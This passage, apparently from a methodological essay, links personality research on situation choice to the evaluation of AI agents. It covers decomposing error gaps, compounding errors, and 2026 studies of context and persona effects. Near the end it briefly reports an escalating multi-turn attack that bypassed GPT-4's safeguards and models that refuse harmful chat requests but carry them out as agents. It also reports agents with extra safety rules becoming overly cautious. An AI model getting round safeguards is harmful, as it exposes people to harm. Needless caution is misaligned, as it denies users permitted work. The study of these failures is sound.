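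Emmons and colleagues calculated 200 correlations, of which 74 were statistically significant; chance alone would produce about ten. This is good evidence of some link between personality and choice, but it is far from 74 separate findings, because sociability and extraversion overlap, and a student who spends more time working usually has less left for recreation. The students also described both their personality and their activities, so anyone who liked to think of themselves as outgoing could have exaggerated both.

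The correlations are about as high as, or somewhat higher than, those Mischel had found between traits and behaviour. Even the largest in the first column, .48 for sociability, leaves 77% of the variation in the number of social events unexplained. Emmons and colleagues conclude that personality is only one influence on these choices. Later experience-sampling studies, which also question people during their normal day, have likewise found that extraverts spend more time with other people.

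Enjoyment did not fully explain students' choices. Those with a high need for achievement chose museums, crafts and music more than other students did, but did not report enjoying them more. Emmons and colleagues suggest that goals may explain such choices, as when a student works long hours to get into medical school. Another possible explanation is that changing situations does little to change people's mood. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found that people's feelings were more consistent across situations than their behaviour was.

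### How choice changes what consistency means

People who return to similar situations will tend to behave in similar ways, even if they have no strong tendency to behave that way elsewhere. Emmons and colleagues think much of the consistency in people's behaviour probably comes about this way. There is moderate support for their assumption that similar situations lead to similar behaviour. In a 1987 study by Champagne and Pervin, summarised by Krahé, the perceived similarity of situations from people's own lives correlated at .36 on average with the similarity of their behaviour in them.

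People's choice of situations also affects how to interpret Epstein's argument for averaging. The earlier calculation gave the stable part of behaviour a variance of .30 and the changing part .70, but did not specify the source of the stable part. Suppose that .05 of the stable variance comes from differences in how people behave in the same situation, that .25 comes from their habit of entering different situations, and that the two sources are independent. The correlation is still .30 between single occasions and .81 between averages of ten.

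Now put everyone in the same situation. The .25 disappears. If the changing part keeps its variance of .70, the correlation between single occasions falls to

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.70}\approx 0.07,$$

and the correlation between averages of ten occasions falls to .42. People who were highly consistent in daily life now look much less so, although their tendencies have not changed. For predicting an ordinary week, the figure of .81 is the right one, as long as people remain free to choose as before. It would be a poor guide to how they would differ if an employer gave them all the same job.

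People's choice of situations can also hide a difference between them, or even reverse it. In the second version of the invented example, Ana rated her anxiety at 8 before a speech and 2 on a quiet evening at home, while Ben's ratings were 4 and 0, so Ana is more anxious in both situations. Suppose she therefore avoids speeches and gives one on one evening in ten, while Ben gives one on nine evenings in ten. Ana's average is then $0.1\times 8+0.9\times 2=2.6$ and Ben's is $0.9\times 4+0.1\times 0=3.6$, which makes Ben appear more anxious than Ana.

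A researcher who records the situation each time can correct this by comparing Ana and Ben in the same situations. But if Ana never gives a speech, she has no rating for that situation, and no statistical method can estimate one without assuming how she would react. Free choice tends to produce such gaps where people differ most, because those who would react badly stay away. Agents can leave the same kind of gap. If one agent always opens the board minutes and another never does, a researcher cannot tell from their reports how the second would have used the minutes.

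### How much people can choose

Most of these studies looked at students' free time, which is one of the least constrained parts of life. Krahé points out that people often end up in situations they would never have chosen and can hardly avoid, such as a dangerous moment in traffic or an unpleasant encounter at work. Money, family duties and timetables limit their options further. A person may also choose a situation without choosing everything that comes with it. Someone who takes a job for the salary has not chosen its bad-tempered manager, even though they met the manager because they took the job.

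If people's situations are largely imposed on them, their choice of situations can explain little of the consistency in their behaviour. A school timetable may make every pupil's week look regular, but this regularity comes from the school and gives no reason to expect regular weeks from the same pupils in the holidays.

Weak effects on single choices could add up. A student who goes to one party meets people who invite her to the next, so a slight preference may lead to a very different social life a year later. Chance events could just as easily cancel out its effect. Researchers would have to follow the same people as they repeatedly choose situations and react to them to tell which happens. Emmons, Diener and Larsen compared traits with activities over a month at most.

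The direction of influence is uncertain too. The correlation of .48 between sociability and social events fits the idea that sociable students seek out company, but going out often may also make students more sociable, or lead them to describe themselves that way. An experimenter could test whether going out has these effects by inviting a random half of a group of students to more events and measuring everyone's sociability again later.

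## How to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of the context

Ben looked more anxious than Ana only because he gave more speeches. Similarly, one AI agent can look more error-prone than another because it more often ends up in contexts where errors are likely. A method from population statistics divides the difference between two agents into a selection part, which comes from how often each agent ends up in each context, and a response part, which comes from how they behave in the same contexts. The method works on any record of what the agents did, but only an experiment can show whether the contexts caused the behaviour.

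### Average behaviour as a weighted sum

An agent's average error rate is a sum over contexts of how often the agent is in each one, times how often it errs there. If $p_k$ is the share of runs in context $k$ and $e_k$ the error rate in that context, the average is

$$\bar e=\sum_k p_k e_k.$$

In a hypothetical example, two agents handle billing complaints. Each chooses whether to open the customer's payment records before deciding on a refund.

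| | Runs in which it reads the records | Error rate with records | Error rate without | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Agent B | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% |

For agent A, the sum is $0.9\times 5+0.1\times 40=8.5$. For agent B, it is $0.5\times 10+0.5\times 30=20$.

A fixed-context test replaces the agent's own frequencies with the designer's. Suppose that the error rates in each context stay the same and that the designer decides who gets the records:

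| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| In use, where each agent chooses | 8.5% | 20% |
| Test that always supplies the records | 5% | 10% |
| Test that supplies them in half of the runs | 22.5% | 20% |

A test that supplies the records in half of the runs reverses the agents' ranking in use. Agent A does better when a test supplies the records in more than two-thirds of runs, and agent B does better when it supplies them less often. A designer who chose one half as a neutral compromise would therefore favour agent B, which makes more than twice as many errors in use.

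Whether such a score misleads depends on how a company plans to use the agents. If its harness pastes the payment records into every complaint, 5% against 10% is the right comparison. If the agents have to open the records themselves, neither test gives the right figures.

### Splitting the gap between two agents

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing death rates. One population may have a higher death rate than another because more of its members are old, or because its members die more often at the same age. Kitagawa's method measures how much each factor contributes to the difference. In 1973 the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder independently published regression methods that do the same for wage gaps.

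Some researchers now call these methods the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the methods coincide only when the outcome has two values, the explanatory variable is categorical and the regression is linear. The billing example fits this case, because each run either ends in an error or doesn't, and the agent either has read the records or hasn't.

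For two agents A and B, Kitagawa's two-part formula is

$$\bar e^B-\bar e^A=\underbrace{\sum_k (p^B_k-p^A_k)\,\frac{e^A_k+e^B_k}{2}}_{\text{selection part}}+\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{p^A_k+p^B_k}{2}\,(e^B_k-e^A_k)}_{\text{response part}}.$$

The selection part is the difference in how often the two agents are in each context, multiplied by their average error rate there and summed over the contexts. The share of runs without the records is 40 percentage points higher for agent B than for agent A. Going without the records raises the error rate by 35 points for agent A and 20 for agent B, or 27.5 on average, so the selection part is $0.4\times 27.5=11$ points.

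The response part compares the agents in the same context. Agent B's error rate is 5 percentage points higher than agent A's with the records and 10 points lower without them. On average, the two agents have the records in 70% of runs, so the response part is $0.7\times 5-0.3\times 10=0.5$ points. Together, the two parts make up the 11.5-point gap.

Even in the same context, the agents' error rates differ, by 5 points in one context and 10 in the other. The response part is small only because these differences nearly cancel, so anyone who reports such a split should also give the error rates for each context.

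Averaging the two agents is also a choice. Instead, one can calculate what would happen if one agent decided whether to read the records and the other made the refund decision:

| | Agent A decides on the refund | Agent B decides on the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A's reading habits | 8.5% | 12% |
| Agent B's reading habits | 22.5% | 20% |

The selection part is 14 points moving down the left-hand column and 8 moving down the right-hand column. The response part is the rest of the 11.5 points, which is −2.5 in the first case and 3.5 in the second. Kitagawa's formula averages the two splits. Her three-part version instead keeps agent A as the reference throughout, with 14 points for selection and 3.5 for response, and reports the remaining −6 points as an interaction. The interaction is negative because agent B, which skips the records more often, also copes better without them.

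Selection accounts for most of the gap in all these versions, but which agent responds better varies between them. The response part is so close to zero that its sign depends on the weights, and reporting only one version would hide this.

The formula also does not show why the agents were in different contexts. If agent B's harness had failed to load the records in some runs, the formula would still count the effect as selection. The selection part measures the effect of the agents' own choices only if both agents had the same harness, the same tasks and the same menu.

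Choice also affects how much a single agent's error rate varies between contexts. When two contexts have error rates that differ by $d$, and the agent is in one of them for a share $p$ of its runs, the standard deviation between contexts is

$$d\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

Letting agents choose their own context can widen the gap between them while reducing the variation within one of them. The gap between the two agents is 2.5 points in the half-and-half test and 11.5 points in use, where they choose their context. The variation within agent A falls from 17.5 points in the test to 10.5 in use, because in use it mostly stays in the context where it makes fewer errors.

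By contrast, the test that always supplies the records understates how much agent A's error rate varies in use, because it includes only one context. The formula also leaves out variation between repeated runs in the same context, which occurs because agent A sometimes errs even with the records open.

### Contexts that a test leaves out

If the half-and-half test reports results separately for each context, a researcher can correct for the frequencies the designer set. Agent A's error rates in the two contexts are 5% and 40%. Weighting them by how often the agent chooses each context, 0.9 and 0.1, gives its error rate in use, 8.5%. The researcher can get these weights only from runs in which the agent is free to choose whether to read the records. Hua and Lian recorded what their agents read, so such data can be collected.

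The test that always supplies the records can't be corrected this way, because it has no runs without them. Either agent's error rate without the records could be anything from 0 to 100%, so agent A's overall error rate in use could be anywhere from 4.5% to 14.5%, and agent B's anywhere from 5% to 55%. These ranges overlap, so the test cannot show which agent will do better in use, however many times we run it.

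The same limit applies to ordinary predictive models. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers a model trained on data from West Virginia and used in Maryland. The paper splits the loss of accuracy into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relation between inputs and outcomes. It compares that relation across the two states using a shared distribution that contains only inputs found in both. Without shared inputs, the split would rest entirely on assumptions.

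Contexts that are rare in a test also cause problems, especially in long runs. Researchers sometimes try to predict how a new agent would do from another agent's recorded runs, by giving more weight to runs the new agent would have been more likely to produce. Each run's weight is the product of the ratios between the two agents' probabilities of taking each action. If the new agent is 1.2 times as likely as the recorded agent to take each of 50 actions, the run gets a weight of about 9,100, and a few such runs can largely determine the estimate. As Gonuguntla notes in *The Replay Gap* (2026), the method also requires that the recorded agent had a real chance of taking the actions the new agent would take. This condition often fails for language models, because their actions are free text.

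Designers can reduce the problem by drawing test contexts from records of real use. But those records come from the agents in use at the time, and a new agent may create contexts that none of them did.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The billing example has one choice and one result, but in a longer run, a mistake at step 3 becomes part of the context at step 4. Robotics researchers studied this problem before there were language-model agents, because a robot that steers slightly wrong soon encounters views of the road that were not in its training data.

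*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) analyses programs that learn by copying an expert, for instance to steer a car in a racing game. Suppose that a task has $T$ steps and that the learner errs with an average probability of $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the expert gets into. If the learner's mistakes didn't affect what it saw next, it would make $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell shows that when its actions do affect what it sees next, the average can be as high as $T^2\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=50$, that is up to 25 mistakes instead of 0.5.

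A simple case reaches this limit. On the expert's route, the learner makes mistakes only at the first step, where it errs half of the time, so its error rate averaged over 50 steps is 1%. If it never returns to the route after a wrong first step, it makes 50 mistakes in half of the runs, or 25 per run on average. If the chance of a first mistake is instead 1% at every step, and the learner still never returns, the expected number of mistakes is about 11.

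Ross and colleagues also prove a bound of $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in the situations the learner itself gets into. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is small. With $u=2$ and the same $\varepsilon$ and $T$, the bound is one extra mistake. If one wrong action can spoil the whole task, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again 25 extra mistakes.

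A test made of recorded conversations can only measure an agent's error rate in contexts that someone else's choices produced. Two agents with the same 1% error rate on such a test could perform very differently in use if one notices that it has opened an outdated file and the other bases its whole report on it. Both formulas give an upper limit on the gap between a score and behaviour in use, not the usual size of that gap.

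Some evidence suggests that language models compound their errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models were more likely to make mistakes when the context contained their own mistakes from earlier turns. Larger models were no less prone to this, but letting models reason before answering reduced it. The study provides evidence about the effect of context that models produce themselves, but not about choice between files or tools.

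### Forced choice and free choice

Kitagawa's method splits a difference in error rates into parts, but on its own it can't show what causes the difference. For example, Agent A might skip the payment records mainly when a complaint is confusing. Some of the 40% error rate would then come from the confusing complaints, and supplying the records would not bring the rate down to 5%.

An experimenter can test this by letting the agent choose in some runs and deciding for it in others. Suppose agent A errs in 8.5% of runs when it chooses freely, as before, but in 7% when the harness always supplies the records. The agent would have read the records anyway in 90% of the supplied runs. If those runs have the usual error rate of 5%, they contribute 4.5 percentage points to the 7% total. The other 10% of runs must contribute the remaining 2.5 points, so their error rate is 25%. Supplying the records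 in runs where agent A would have skipped them therefore lowers the error rate by 15 points, from 40% to 25%, which is less than the 35-point difference in the original table.

Knox, Yamamoto and colleagues (2019) give the general theory for this kind of calculation in *Design, Identification, and Sensitivity Analysis for Patient Preference Trials*. They wanted to know how partisan television affects people who would choose to watch it, since an average over everyone could hide a strong effect on people who never would. They asked 3,023 American adults which of four programmes they would choose, followed by some unrelated questions. They then randomly assigned each person either to a programme or to a free choice between programmes.

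With only two options, forced and free runs are enough to calculate the effect separately for those who would choose each one. With three or more, they give only a range, unless we assume that any gap between people's stated and actual choices is unrelated to the outcome. An agent with forty files has far more than two options, so experimenters will usually have to group them, for example by comparing runs with and without the board minutes. Asking a model beforehand which file it would open is a poor substitute for letting it choose, for the same reasons that questionnaires are a poor guide to what agents do.

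The calculation also assumes that an option has the same effect whether someone chose it or had it imposed. Knox and colleagues call this the assumption of no design effect. It may fail for people, who may put more effort into something they picked themselves, and it may fail for agents too. An agent that opened the payment records has often just written down why it needed them. This note stays in its context and may guide how it reads the records, while an agent that receives them from the harness has no such note.

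The doubly randomised preference trial is designed to separate the effect of choosing a treatment from the effect of the treatment itself. It randomly assigns participants to one of two groups. People in the first group choose their treatment, and people in the second are randomly assigned one. Marcus, Stuart and colleagues (2012) describe using this design to estimate how being assigned a treatment differs from choosing it, since people may comply better and be more motivated when they get the treatment they prefer.

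In *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008) used a closely related design with 445 students. They randomly assigned 235 to training in either mathematics or vocabulary. The other 210 chose between the two, and 62% chose vocabulary. Students who chose their training attended the same 15-minute sessions as those who were assigned it, and all students took the same tests afterwards.

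| Advantage over students with the other training | Assigned at random | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics training, mathematics score out of 18 | 4.01 | 5.01 |
| Vocabulary training, vocabulary score out of 30 | 8.25 | 9.00 |

Training seemed to work better for students who had chosen it, by 1.00 and 0.75 points, although the evidence that these differences weren't due to chance was borderline. Students who liked mathematics were more likely to choose mathematics and also did better on the mathematics test. After Shadish and colleagues adjusted for earlier test scores, attitudes to the two subjects and other things measured beforehand, the effects of training for students who had chosen it were 3.85 and 8.21 points. These are so close to the effects under random assignment that choosing itself can have added little, at least in such short sessions.

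The adjustment worked because the researchers had measured why students chose as they did. Adjusting only for sex, age, marital status and ethnicity removed at most 43% of the discrepancy, and one version of that adjustment slightly increased it. A researcher who has only logs of agents choosing freely faces the same risk, because the length and topic of each complaint may not explain why agent A skipped the records.

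Agents are easier to study than students. An experimenter can give the same agent the same complaint a hundred times under each condition, but a student can learn a word for the first time only once. Human participants can also refuse their assigned condition, as nearly two-thirds did in an earlier preference trial that Shadish and colleagues discuss. An agent can't refuse when the experimenter controls the harness, although it may still ignore the records it receives.

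### Handing one agent's context to another

Experimenters can also have one agent gather the material and another act on it. They can then measure the two mixed cells, which combine one agent's reading habits with the other's refund decisions and had to be calculated in the billing example.

Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built seven text games for this purpose in *LatentGym*. In one, the agent guesses a whole number between 1 and 1,000 in each of ten rounds. It is not told that the answer is always one of the same two numbers, such as 137 and 793. In their illustration, an agent needs nine turns in the first round, when it keeps halving the range, but only one in the last, after it has noticed the pattern. After one of the rounds, a second agent takes over with the full history and plays the rest.

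If agents A and B each play the opening rounds of a game and the same agent finishes both games, any difference in the later score comes from the histories A and B left. If the same agent opens both games and A and B each finish one, the difference comes from how they use that history. Mittal and colleagues call these differences the gains from exploration and exploitation, which correspond closely to the selection and response parts. They report each gain twice, once with each agent in the fixed role, which guards against the result depending on the choice of reference agent, as it did in the billing example. When they trained agents on whole sequences of related games, both exploration and exploitation improved, and which improved more depended on the game. These results are evidence about both choice and response, in games where the useful information is simple and known to the experimenter.

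Gonuguntla ran a similar handover on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, with two small Qwen models. One model started work on a bug. At 30% and at 70% of its run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the state of the computer, copied the conversation up to that point and let either the same model or the other one continue. The runs continued by the same model served as controls, because a model doesn't always repeat itself when given the same input.

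After an early handover, the new model's first action differed from the recorded one in 74% of cases when the larger model took over and in 77% when the smaller one did. In the controls, it differed in 35% and 6% of cases. Both models had the same context at that point, so the excess over the controls comes from a difference in how they respond to it. But the first action determines what the model reads next, so from the second step onwards the contexts differ as well.

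Opening the payment records is a response to the complaint, so a difference in response at one step can become a difference in selection at the next. How much of a gap counts as selection depends on where the researcher draws the line between context and behaviour, and it is best to draw it before looking at the results. In the billing example, the context is whether the agent has read the records, and the behaviour is the refund decision.

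Gonuguntla's experiment is a pilot with 30 tasks in each comparison, and the models on their own solved at most 3% of them. It shows that the two models quickly diverged from the same starting point, but it provides little evidence about how often this changes whether a capable agent succeeds.

The main objection to all such handovers is that the second agent receives a record of actions it would not have taken. Agent B might do badly with agent A's context because the context lacks a file B needs, or because B has to continue a plan that makes little sense to it. *New Model, Old Habits* defines inherited context as context that comes partly or entirely from other models' interactions. The objection is stronger if models can tell that they did not take the earlier actions.

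*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks eight models whether somebody inserted any of their earlier replies into the conversation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) argues that language models, once they have been trained as assistants, recognise text they generated and react to it. If that is right, an agent may treat a copied history differently from its own, even when the files are identical.

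Experimenters can check how much this matters by varying what they hand over. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) compares passing on the raw history, the history without the earlier model's reasoning, and a summary. For the billing agents, experimenters could give agent B the payment records in agent A's full history, in a history from one of agent B's own earlier runs, or as a plain attachment to the complaint. If agent B errs equally often in all three cases, the presence of agent A's actions probably does little harm. If it does worse only with agent A's history, the handover has measured agent B's reaction to agent A's way of working as well as its use of the records.

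## How language models behave when someone else sets the context

An agent's choice of what to read can matter only if context affects its behaviour. Several studies from 2026 test whether it does by giving the same model different contexts, but they do not show which context an agent would have chosen for itself.

### Better and worse instructions

Bousetouane (2026), in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone*, kept the model fixed and compared three versions of the rest of the agent's setup. Agents built on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 worked on customer support, healthcare claims and contract drafting across 300 conversations of 25 turns each. The poor setup gave the agent a vague role, little reference material, and weak or missing guidance on its tools. The structured setup gave it a clear role, precise tool descriptions and documents to rely on. The hardened setup added safety rules, such as when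 to refuse a request and when to ask for confirmation before acting.

| Average per conversation | Poor | Structured | Hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall behaviour score | 3.15 | 5.49 | 5.16 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.95 | 4.80 |
| Tool use | 3.46 | 6.25 | 5.82 |
| Critical failures | 4.11 | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Quality of the context | 4.37 | 8.08 | 8.68 |

The structured setup had about two-thirds fewer critical failures than the poor one, although it added only 340 tokens to each call. The hardened setup had the highest context quality score, but agents did slightly worse with it than with the structured one. Bousetouane suggests that the extra rules made the agents more cautious.

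A panel of language models, run by Bousetouane's own testing software, did all of this scoring, for both the contexts and the behaviour. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the project that publishes the software. The paper reports no comparison with human ratings. It also reports no error bars, so the difference between 5.49 and 5.16 may be due to chance. In a separate test, where an agent wrote a policy document, two of the software's measures gave conflicting results. With the poor setup, the document scored only 2 out of 10 for avoiding invented content, but a detector of unsupported claims found none.

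Bousetouane also argues that the quality of a context predicts specific kinds of behaviour. For example, the score for reference material correlates at .63 with avoiding invented content, and the score for tool descriptions correlates at .47 with tool use. But the structured setup was better than the poor one on all seven quality criteria, so almost any criterion would correlate with almost any measure of behaviour. An experimenter would have to improve the reference material alone to isolate its effect.

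The large gap between the poor and structured setups is probably real, because agents in the poor setup lacked things their tasks required. It is weak evidence about the effects of smaller differences in context, such as whether an agent reads last year's accounts or the board minutes.

### Imaginary places and life events

*PTCBench* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing a situation to a model changes its answers to a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood), each scored up to 60. After a first round, the researchers told the model that it was in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, and was going through one of six life events, such as a marriage or a divorce, then gave it the questionnaire again. They collected 39,240 trait records from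 four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b) and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, which both ran GPT-4o-mini.

When GPT-4o-mini was told that it was going through a divorce, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its agreeableness by 5.6, while its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Places had less effect, and in the detailed results for GPT-4o-mini, the estimated effect of every place is far smaller than its standard error.

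The second prompt instructed the model to immerse itself in the situation, which "might subtly influence" its reactions, and included the model's earlier scores. A person given these instructions would guess that the researcher expected a change. The experiment therefore shows that a model can play someone who is getting divorced, but not that it would behave differently if a user happened to mention a divorce.

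Some of the published figures also look unreliable. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, the detailed effects of life events are the human figures multiplied by a nearly constant factor for each trait. For example, Claude's effect on openness is about 1.3 times the human one for all six events. Independent measurements would be unlikely to produce such a steady ratio. According to the text, Claude's conscientiousness dropped by more than 12 points after a divorce, but the table shows a small rise. Higher neuroticism is also described as harming GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning, although the model's average test score went up in every context listed. For GPT-4o-mini, the text and the table do agree on the direction of the life events' effects.

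Yu and colleagues conclude that models often react much more strongly to life events than people do. But their human figures come from long-term studies of people who married or lost a job, whereas the models answered right after reading about such an event. It would be fairer to compare the models with people who only imagine these events.

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, found the opposite when they compared simulated people with real Reddit users. Models acting out a fixed written profile behaved almost the same in every situation, while the real users varied far more. The studies differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the conflict is that only Yu and colleagues told their models that the situation might influence them. How strongly a model reacts to a context may depend a good deal on whether it has been told that the context could affect it.

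### One personality prompt in four conversations

Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) looked at behaviour as well as language in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*. They gave an agent a short description that set one of the five traits high or low, such as "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic" for high extraversion. The agent then had four conversations with a second agent that had no personality prompt: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a museum fire, and a talk with someone who was upset.

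Two of these conversations could end in an agreement:

| Trait in the prompt | Refund dispute, high | Refund dispute, low | Artworks, high | Artworks, low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

On average, the agents reached agreement in 7% of refund disputes and 65% of decisions about artworks. The task accounts for 77% of the variation in this table, the personality prompt for 10%, and the interaction between the two, which here includes chance, for 13%. These shares come from the same calculation used for Ana and Ben's anxiety. As in that example, other tasks could give very different shares.

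Chance may have a large effect on these results. Han and colleagues don't name the model or report the number of conversations, but every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests ten conversations per cell. If so, the difference between 20% and 0% in the refund dispute comes from two conversations.

Some prompts shifted behaviour in the same direction in both tasks. Agents with a high-agreeableness prompt gave up more than 40% of the refund by the end, while those with a low-agreeableness prompt gave up less than 10%. The high-agreeableness agents also moved further from their first ranking of the artworks. But agents with a high-neuroticism prompt agreed more about artworks and slightly less about refunds.

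Han and colleagues interpret such differences as sensible adaptation to context, not inconsistency. To support this, they would have to show that the same pattern returns when they repeat the conversations, as Mischel and Shoda did with the children at the summer camp.

The personality prompt could also have had an effect through what Buss called evocation, since a hostile opening may provoke a hostile reply and make agreement less likely. Giving agents with different personality prompts the same half-finished conversation could separate this from the prompt's direct effect.

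### From answers to actions

PTCBench measures what models report about themselves. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that it takes two assumptions to get from such answers to the safety of agents. One is that the answers still hold once a harness lets the model act. The other is that behaviour in some situations generalises to the rest. They concentrate on the first assumption. The four differences they see between answering and acting each give a reason to doubt it:

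- Inputs: models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. If a model predicts different behaviour for two descriptions of the same situation, at least one prediction must be wrong.
- Outputs: a questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made options, while an agent puts together its own sequence of actions. Each step may look harmless even if the whole sequence does damage.
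- Interaction: problems may appear only after many turns. One attack that escalates a conversation gradually got past GPT-4's safeguards 56% of the time.
- Internal processing: a harness can make a model plan, reason at length or consult a memory. In one experiment, a simple harness raised a model's success rate at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%.

The puzzle result concerns ability, and a harness that makes a model better at arithmetic doesn't necessarily make it more or less honest. Comparisons of the same model in a chat and as an agent are more relevant. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite two such comparisons. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that standard training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

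These studies compare two kinds of behaviour, since refusing a request in a chat is also an action. A direct test would ask a model what it would do in a situation and then put it in that situation. *The Personality Illusion*, a 2025 workshop paper by Pengrui Han and colleagues, comes closer to such a test. According to *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026), it showed that giving a model a persona can change its self-reports while having only a weak effect on its behaviour.

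Zhang and colleagues provide evidence that some dispositions carry over from one kind of task to another. They adapted Funder's scheme for studying persons, situations and behaviours together. They replaced the person with a feature inside the model, meaning a pattern in its internal activity that tends to occur with a certain kind of content. They worked with one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

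To find such features, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each trait, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation in opposite ways. They looked for features that were active much more often for one side than for the other, and chose one per trait. Then they added or subtracted that feature's pattern while the model gave advice in a separate set of everyday situations. The table gives the share of valid answers in which the model chose an option typical of someone high in the trait:

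| Trait | Feature subtracted | No change | Feature added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 63% | 71% | 78% |
| Conscientiousness | 83% | 87% | 90% |
| Extraversion | 40% | 45% | 66% |
| Neuroticism | 10% | 21% | 44% |
| Openness | 52% | 52% | 54% |

The same changes also affected the model's performance on a social skills test. Adding the extraversion feature improved expressive skills but made the model worse at managing details. Adding the agreeableness feature gave better anger management than subtracting it, but lowered performance on several tasks that require initiative. Zhang and colleagues note that these patterns resemble findings about people, but with so many skills and published findings to compare, some matches were likely by chance.

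This is better evidence for a shared disposition than a correlation between two questionnaires, because the researchers changed something inside the model and saw effects in different tasks. But openness hardly changed, and all the tasks called for written answers rather than actions with tools. Researchers still need to test, separately for each disposition and each harness, whether a disposition that appears in written answers also appears in actions.

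### What takes the place of the person

These studies treat different things as the equivalent of a person. Yu and colleagues use a model or an agent framework, Han and colleagues use a personality prompt, Zhang and colleagues use an internal feature, and Harry and Feng use a written profile. The question rarely arises in human research, because each person has one body and one life history.

A model starts every run with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training) and knows nothing of its earlier runs unless the harness supplies a record. Without that record, it can't answer a questionnaire by thinking back to how it has behaved, as a person can. The week-to-week stability that Fleeson found in people also loses most of its meaning for a model, because its average behaviour over many runs will stay the same as long as its weights, settings and prompts do.

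Repeated runs of a model are observations of a single subject, even when many copies run at once. PTCBench's 39,240 records can give precise averages for the six systems it tested, but they are a weak basis for claims about language models in general.

People can also use a prompt to change a model's apparent personality. When Yu and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to be high or low in extraversion, its scores averaged 52.5 and 20.9 respectively, a gap about three times the drop it showed after an imagined divorce. The harness can affect its scores too. In several places, conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points when GPT-4o-mini ran in AutoGen, but typically by only about 2 when it ran alone.

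When we study how a model behaves in use, the closest equivalent of a person is therefore the model together with its harness and standing instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that outside developers can put the same model into any number of harnesses, so a result for one combination of model and harness may not hold for another.

With this unit, researchers can still divide variance into shares. Because they can repeat a context exactly, they can also separate an interaction from variation between repeated runs. If they run every model in every harness, they can measure the effects of model and harness separately. But they must keep all the runs. Yu and colleagues automatically repeated assessments when the scores from several runs disagreed too much, which hides some of the variation that the calculation should include.

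Researchers can also still use if-then profiles. They could measure each combination of model and harness in several contexts and test whether its pattern of behaviour across them is stable, as in the summer camp study. They should also vary the wording of each context, so that they don't mistake a reaction to one phrase for a reaction to the situation.

The limits of a personality scale can make two characters played by the same model falsely appear to react in opposite ways. In PTCBench, an imagined divorce raised GPT-4o-mini's neuroticism score by 6.2 points when the prompt had set it low, but lowered it by 2.7 when the prompt had set it high. The second prompt had already brought the score to 55 out of 60, so it had little room to rise.

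When a model plays many different people, it may give them little individuality. Harry and Feng point out that with a fixed persona, the model's output depends only on the written profile and the situation, apart from chance. Two simulated people with the same profile will therefore tend to react alike, even if the real people they represent are very different. They propose letting the situation activate one of several identities, such as parent or employee, before the model responds. In their tests, this brought the variation between situations closer to that of real people, but the part of the variation specific to each individual stayed near zero in every system.

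Agents that keep notes between runs acquire a history, which makes them more like people. Two copies of the same model in the same harness may start out identical, then read different files and write different notes. After a month, a researcher would have to count each copy's notes as part of the unit being studied. Some of the difference between the copies would come from what each had chosen to read and record.

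## How agents choose what to read and what to keep in memory

If two copies of an agent read different files for a month, their behaviour will diverge only as far as those files affect their work. In *WorkWorlds*, a study of a reconstructed pharmaceutical company, Hua and Lian recorded what agents read and how well they did the job, so their results bear on both how much agents' reading differs and how much it affects their work.

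### A nine-file folder and a whole workplace

The eight tasks come from past events at a real company, which donated its records. They include auditing a supplier's change and assessing a product's shelf life, and they have 72 scoring criteria in total. Each of the three agents did each task eight times, for a total of 192 runs. In four of the eight, the agent had everything the employee could see, and in the other four it had a folder chosen by one of two experts, with two runs per expert. The experts could only pick existing files, not rename, summarise or add to them.

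Agents passed 76.7% of the criteria with an expert's folder and 68.0% with the full workplace. The 95% confidence interval for this gap of 8.7 percentage points runs from 1.0 to 15.6. The raw counts, which differ slightly from these adjusted figures, show how the gap arose:

| | Expert's folder | Full workplace |
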